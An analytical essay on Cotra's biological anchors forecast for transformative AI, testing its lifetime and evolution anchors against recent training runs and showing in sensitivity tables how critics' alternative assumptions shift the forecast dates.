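Several readers found it odd that discovering a better recipe could put transformative AI further off, since the old one still worked. The effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If transformative AI needs a certain level of performance, a better recipe reaches it sooner. Cotra instead fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and used the scaling law to work out the data, so her estimate of total compute rises if the law implies more data. This is a weakness of using the brain to set model size, because the brain may be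 large for reasons that don't apply to computers. For example, a child can't double the amount of experience it gets, as a developer often can with training data.

### Testing the lifetime anchor against real training runs

Grok 4's training used about 500 times the raw lifetime count of 1e24 FLOP. The adjusted median of 1e28 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's compute has to be multiplied by the algorithmic gain since 2020 before the two can be compared.

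| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (Cotra's setting for this anchor) | 2.7 times | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 50% (Crox's conservative scenario) | 7.6 times | 4e27 FLOP |
| 68% (the image classifiers) | 13 times | 7e27 FLOP |
| 150% (halving every nine months) | 100 times | 5e28 FLOP |
| 200% (Epoch AI's estimate) | 240 times | 1.2e29 FLOP |

Developers passed the median if algorithms improved by more than about 82% a year. Cotra limits the total gain for this anchor to a factor of 100, which lowers the last figure to 5e28, still above the median.

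No economic transformation has followed. Cotra's definition requires world growth to reach ten times its earlier rate, and it is nowhere near that. Waiting for a change that large before looking for signs of a takeoff would be a mistake, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* sets out a more sensitive test. It fits a trend to each economic indicator using data up to 2019, simulates alternative histories from that trend to estimate how far the indicator might stray by chance, and then grades recent values as evidence for or against a takeoff.

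Growth figures lag behind what models can do, though, because firms need time to reorganise around them, so direct measurements of capability are better evidence. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), extending the trend put month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away.

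So today's models fall short of Cotra's virtual remote worker, which counts against the plain lifetime anchor. Training with 1e24 FLOP, or even 5e26, using 2025 methods does not produce a transformative model. The simplified bell curves that reproduced Cotra's forecast earlier can also be used to estimate how much this weakens the adjusted anchor. If 1.2e29 FLOP wasn't enough, about 60% of the lifetime distribution is ruled out, and the anchor's weight falls from 5% to about 2%. If Grok 4 was equivalent to only 1.3e27 FLOP, the weight falls to about 3%.

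This doesn't affect Byrnes's version, because scaling up existing algorithms doesn't test his belief in a much better one. The capabilities also appeared at amounts of compute for which Cotra had already reduced the anchor's probability. Models that do many hours of skilled work aren't transformative, but they make that reduction look somewhat too large.

Alexander goes further and says METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, whose horizon is seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR and Cotra use "horizon" for different quantities. METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a change helped. A model that trained mostly on guessing the next word and can now do a day's work is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training carries over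 to long tasks. The short-horizon anchor also has a median of 1e31 FLOP, and no known run has come within a factor of 80 of that, even with threefold algorithmic progress.

### Why the evolution anchor has no such test

A failure at 1.2e29 FLOP is almost no evidence for or against an estimate of 1e41 FLOP. Under the same simplified curves, less than 1% of the evolution distribution lies below 1.2e29. Someone who thought in 2020 that training would need as much computation as evolution used should have expected no transformative AI in the next six years, and so should someone who favoured any of the middle anchors.

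If a developer builds transformative AI with 1e30 FLOP, that will show that the evolution total was far too high as an estimate of the minimum compute needed. The total would still be valid as an upper bound. The result also would not refute the estimate of how much computation evolution performed, because that depends on the number of worms and the speed of their neurons, which no AI project can measure.

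A direct test would run something like the evolutionary search on computers to see whether it works. At Cotra's 2025 price of 4e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost $2.5e23.

### The dispute over whether the method worked

Alexander regards the record as mostly a success for Cotra's approach. Progress since 2020 came largely from more compute, and researchers could express improvements in technique as equivalent multiples of compute. He thinks the model had the right structure but one badly wrong number, which he grants was enough to ruin its conclusion.

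A critic on LessWrong replied that a forecast should be judged only on its accuracy, and that Cotra's date was wrong while Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier one was right. The critic thinks it should have been a warning that nematodes made up almost all of a calculation of what it takes to build a mind. In his view, a method that produces such a result no longer reflects its subject, and there is no reason to trust its other outputs. He compares it with an economist whose growth forecast is a sensible 2.5%, but who gives a tenth of the probability to the Second Coming and another tenth to aliens arriving with advanced technology. The extremes may cancel out, but the prime minister should still replace the economist.

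Alexander's defence is that the extremes do cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. The simplified reconstruction supports this: dropping the lifetime and evolution anchors, and sharing their weight among the middle three horizons and the genome, moves the probability for 2050 from 54% to 56%. This shows that the worms in the evolution anchor didn't cause the late date, but it doesn't answer the critic, who questions whether the middle anchors deserve any more trust than the worms do.

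The critic argues more generally that multiplying rough guesses works only if every guess is roughly right and belongs in the calculation, and that averaging several such calculations helps only if at least some of them are sound. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four or five, which is tolerable. Algorithmic progress belonged in the calculation, but the guess for it was off by a little over a factor of two per year, which compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years.

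They also disagree about reasoning models. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and notes that progress sped up even though each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Redwood Research also thinks GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, which would suggest that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The critic sees this as the sort of new idea that Yudkowsky said would upset the extrapolation. Alexander sees a bend in the trend around 2024, but considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

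A reader defending Cotra added that running a model for longer on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. That is a reasonable objection to treating the change as a new paradigm. But Cotra's model leaves out the computation used while answering and compares only the cost of training with what a developer can pay. Counting the improvement as algorithmic progress would make the framework fit the facts, though that term would then cover almost anything.

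Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so neither side can yet use its arrival date as evidence. When Alexander and the critic call the 2050s too late, they are comparing Cotra's forecast with what people expect now. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find a better paradigm before 2050. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up, although no new paradigm has appeared.

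A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had settled the conclusion in advance. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had assumed a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date socially acceptable. Alexander answered that she had only one relevant study and little choice. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revisions, which moved the median by ten years without simply raising that rate, as proof that she had plenty of choice. Cotra had written that admitting a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a motive to revise her forecast slowly. She had also written that most of her friends already expected short timelines, which gave her a motive to shorten it.

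Two earlier critics had come closer to the fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model only restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but he also noticed that the algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered the rates of progress as single numbers instead of ranges. Alexander agrees that ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms, and would have given early dates more probability. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's median forecast.

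## Measuring how far the dates move when an assumption changes

An error in a compute estimate matters to a forecaster only through the years it adds or removes. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the conversion is

years per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ log₁₀(g)

Compute grows tenfold in 1.8 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and in just under one year at the 10.7-fold growth that Crox found in Epoch AI's data. The adjusted lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP and the evolution median of 1e41 FLOP are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so compute would take about 23 years to grow from one to the other at the first rate and about 13 years at the second, if growth never slows.

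Growth slows in Cotra's model, and the two dates are 50 years apart. The table shows the rule applied to her settings for the evolution anchor, with each term growing at a constant rate until it reaches its limit.

| Period | What is still growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Budgets, FLOP per dollar, algorithms | 2.6 times | 2.4 |
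| 2042 to 2053 | FLOP per dollar, algorithms, budgets at 3% a year | 1.9 times | 3.5 |
| 2053 to 2078 | FLOP per dollar, budgets at 3% a year | 1.4 times | 7.5 |
| After 2078 | Budgets at 3% a year | 1.03 times | 78 |

The lifetime date falls in the first period, where even a tenfold error moves it by less than three years. The evolution date falls right at the end of the third, so raising the requirement moves the date much more than lowering it. Halving the evolution requirement brings the date forward by about two years, from 2078 to 2075. Doubling it, as simulating the animals' world might, delays the date to 2096. The lower ceiling of 2e40 FLOP that Ahuja and Schmidt proposed would give 2072. With Cotra's logistic curves the slowdown is more gradual, but increases in the requirement still move the date more than decreases do.

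### One change at a time

The dates in the next table are calculated from Cotra's settings, using the same simplified growth, and none is a published result. Each row changes only one assumption. Before 2025, spending follows the early burst she expected.

| Assumption changed | Lifetime anchor affordable | Evolution anchor affordable |
|---|---|---|
| None | late 2027 | 2078 |
| Matching any nervous system takes 100 times more FLOP/s | late 2031 | after 2100 |
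| Matching any nervous system takes 100 times fewer FLOP/s | early 2025 | 2063 |
| No efficiency penalty on the lifetime count | mid-2024 | 2078 |
| Evolution total six orders of magnitude higher, for luck | late 2027 | after 2100 |
| Evolution anchor's weight cut from 10% to 3% | late 2027 | 2078 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to Cotra's limits | early 2024 | 2078 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | early 2024 | 2041 |
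| Chip prices stop falling in 2040 | late 2027 | after 2100 |

None of these changes moves the lifetime date by more than about four years. One reason is that Cotra's adjustment against low levels of compute partly offsets any reduction in the requirement. A bell curve centred on 1e27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, reproduces her median of 1e28 once the adjustment is applied. Removing the penalty of 1,000 centres the curve on 1e24, and the same adjustment then gives a median of about 4e26. A thousandfold reduction therefore lowers the median only about 25-fold. With neither the penalty nor the adjustment, the lifetime count of 1e24 FLOP would have been affordable in early 2021.

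The evolution date is much less stable. If matching a nervous system takes 100 times more computation than Cotra assumed, every kind of progress except economic growth reaches its limit before the requirement is met. Economic growth of 3% a year would then take until about 2230 to close the gap. The correction for luck would give about 2540. I wouldn't treat either date as a forecast, since both extend one growth rate for centuries after all other progress has stopped. Under constant growth at the 2025 rate, a requirement six orders of magnitude higher would delay the date by only 14 years.

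A commenter on Sempere's post reached a similar conclusion without doing the arithmetic. He guessed that enough compute to rerun evolution might be available in "2090 or so", and said that requiring a few more orders of magnitude of compute could delay that by decades or even centuries.

Faster algorithmic progress brings the evolution date forward only if algorithms can also improve further than Cotra expected. She limits their total gain to 100,000-fold, and they reach that limit by 2053 even at her slower rate, 25 years before the evolution date. Tripling efficiency every year therefore doesn't move the date at all if the limit stays in place. Without the limit, the same tripling brings the date forward to 2041. The limit matters little for the lifetime anchor, because the requirement comes within reach just before algorithms hit it.

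### What the evolution anchor contributes to the whole forecast

Reducing the evolution anchor's weight changes the combined probability but not the date from either anchor. The simplified reconstruction of Cotra's forecast can estimate that probability. Its median is 2047, somewhat earlier than her 2052, so the differences between the rows below are more useful than the values themselves.

| Change to the evolution anchor | By 2050 | By 2100 |
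|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 80% |
| Total raised from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP | 52% | 76% |
| Weight cut to 3%, the rest shared among the other anchors | 57% | 83% |
| Weight cut to 3%, the rest moved to "none of these is enough" | 53% | 76% |
| Whole weight moved to "none of these is enough" | 52% | 75% |

Sharing the lost weight among the other anchors moves the median two years earlier, to 2045. Raising the total to 1e47 moves it one year later. Where the seven points of weight go matters as much as the cut. Someone who thinks evolution was inefficient should move them to the anchors that require less compute, while someone who doubts that rerunning evolution would work at all should move them to "none".

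Sempere roughly estimated how much doubt about the evolution anchor should change a forecast. He suggested widening timelines slightly towards later years, by between 0.1% and 10%, but didn't recalculate a date. The low figure is for someone who tracks their timelines in a spreadsheet and doesn't much care about this anchor. The high figure is for someone who moves all of the anchor's weight to much longer timelines and also greatly preferred Cotra's forecast to the alternatives by Carlsmith and Davidson. If he means percentage points off the chance of transformative AI this century, the last row of the table suggests that 10 is about double what it should be, because half of the evolution distribution was already out of reach in 2100.

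Sempere thought the update could be much larger for anyone who relied mainly on this anchor, which he had found a particularly forceful argument himself. This surprised the commenter who had called six orders of magnitude a minor change to Cotra's bottom line, because he had assumed that everyone used the anchor as a loose upper bound. Another participant complained that the commenter had first defended the bound and then, when challenged, said that the anchor barely affected timelines anyway.

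They were partly arguing about different forecasts. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example, who spreads probability evenly below the evolution total, projects algorithmic progress using Cotra's settings for the medium-horizon anchor. With a ceiling of 1e41 FLOP, a developer can afford the median compute requirement in about 2038. Raising the ceiling to 1e47 moves that date to the late 2050s, a delay of nearly twenty years, compared with one year in Cotra's weighted model.

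### Cotra's and Hobbhahn's alternative settings

Cotra published results for conservative and aggressive assumptions as well as for her best guess. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these results.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
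| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The conservative median is sometimes given as 2080. The chance by 2036 varies more than twentyfold across these columns, but the chance by 2100 varies by only half. Cotra described the 2036 range as one that "could potentially be defensible", which is a weaker claim than a statistical confidence interval would make. A reader of the review made the same point when he advised against averaging the two outer columns, because he saw no reason to expect the best guess to lie midway between them.

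The shape of the curve between 2036 and 2100 also matters. The review fitted smooth distributions to Cotra's figures for those two years alone, which gave a probability of about 40% by 2060, although her median is 2050. Her probability is concentrated in the middle decades, when the neural network anchors become affordable, and a curve fitted to two points misses this.

Hobbhahn reran the model with his own numbers in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His "independent impression" also allows for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and regulation.

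| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | His aggressive version | His independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's FLOP/s relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lifetime weight | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Evolution weight | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
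| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Because he changed several settings at once, his dates don't show how much each one matters. In the reconstruction, cutting the evolution weight accounts for about two of the 16 years between Cotra's median and his best guess. Shrinking the model from ten times the brain's rate to a third of the brain's rate has a much larger effect, because a smaller model also needs less training data. That change alone moves the reconstruction's median from 2047 to about 2038. This somewhat overstates the effect, because a lower requirement should also mean removing more probability to account for nobody having built transformative AI by 2020.

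One of Hobbhahn's changes made his dates later, because he expected chip prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. He withdrew this change in December 2023, explaining that he had relied on figures for 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use less precise numbers and specialised circuits. By then his median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier, so he considered even the aggressive version too conservative.

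He also thinks the fixed halving times for prices and algorithms make the model overconfident, and would replace them with distributions that can change over time. Cotra spreads probability over many possible training requirements, but compares them all with the same projection of what a developer can afford.

The reconstruction gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030 at Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress, and 33% if algorithms improve threefold every year without limit. A forecaster in 2020 who thought the two equally likely would have said about 21%, twice the estimate from Cotra's rates alone. A fair treatment would also include slower progress and an early end to falling prices, which would add probability to late dates.

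### Whether the result only restates hardware progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist's main criticism was that Cotra's whole model is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computation. If the price keeps falling for long enough, a developer can afford any finite amount of compute, even enough to simulate 500 million years of animal evolution, and the anchors would then add little to the forecast.

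Karnofsky points out that the model gives a high probability of transformative AI this century from essentially every angle, aggressive or conservative. But all those angles share a projection of hardware prices, which could explain why the forecast seems so robust. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if that projection were wrong.

Freezing each source of growth at its 2025 level in the reconstruction, while the other two continue, gives a rough test.

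| Frozen at its 2025 level | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 80% |
| FLOP per dollar | 27% | 33% |
| Budgets | 30% | 60% |
| Algorithms | 34% | 65% |

Nostalgebraist's objection that the forecast depends mainly on computation getting cheaper is largely right for 2100. The probability of transformative AI by then falls 47 percentage points if computation doesn't get cheaper, compared with 20 if budgets don't grow and 15 if algorithms don't improve. The objection is much weaker for 2050, because the three assumptions matter about equally for that date.

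The two biological anchors also depend very unequally on continued declines in computing prices. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, the lifetime anchor's date would move only from late 2027 to early 2029. For the evolution anchor to become affordable by 2100, prices would have to keep falling until about 2075, and Cotra found progress hard to predict beyond 2040.

Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argued that the model is still useful because it calculates when transformative AI would arrive if those assumptions hold. I think he is right that a conditional forecast can be informative, but the meteor is a poor comparison. A civilisation-ending impact this century is very unlikely, whereas many forecasters would expect a serious slowdown in chip progress before 2075.

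Alexander's better reply is that what happens to Moore's law after 2040 may not matter, because he thinks AI is on track to reach human level before the law breaks down. He also grants Nostalgebraist's more general point that an elaborate model can depend heavily on one or two uncertain numbers. In his view, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

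The reconstruction agrees only if it also removes Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. With a threefold gain every year, its median moves from 2047 to 2033 without the limits, but only to 2046 with them. Five years of threefold gains would exceed her limit for the anchors that need the least compute.
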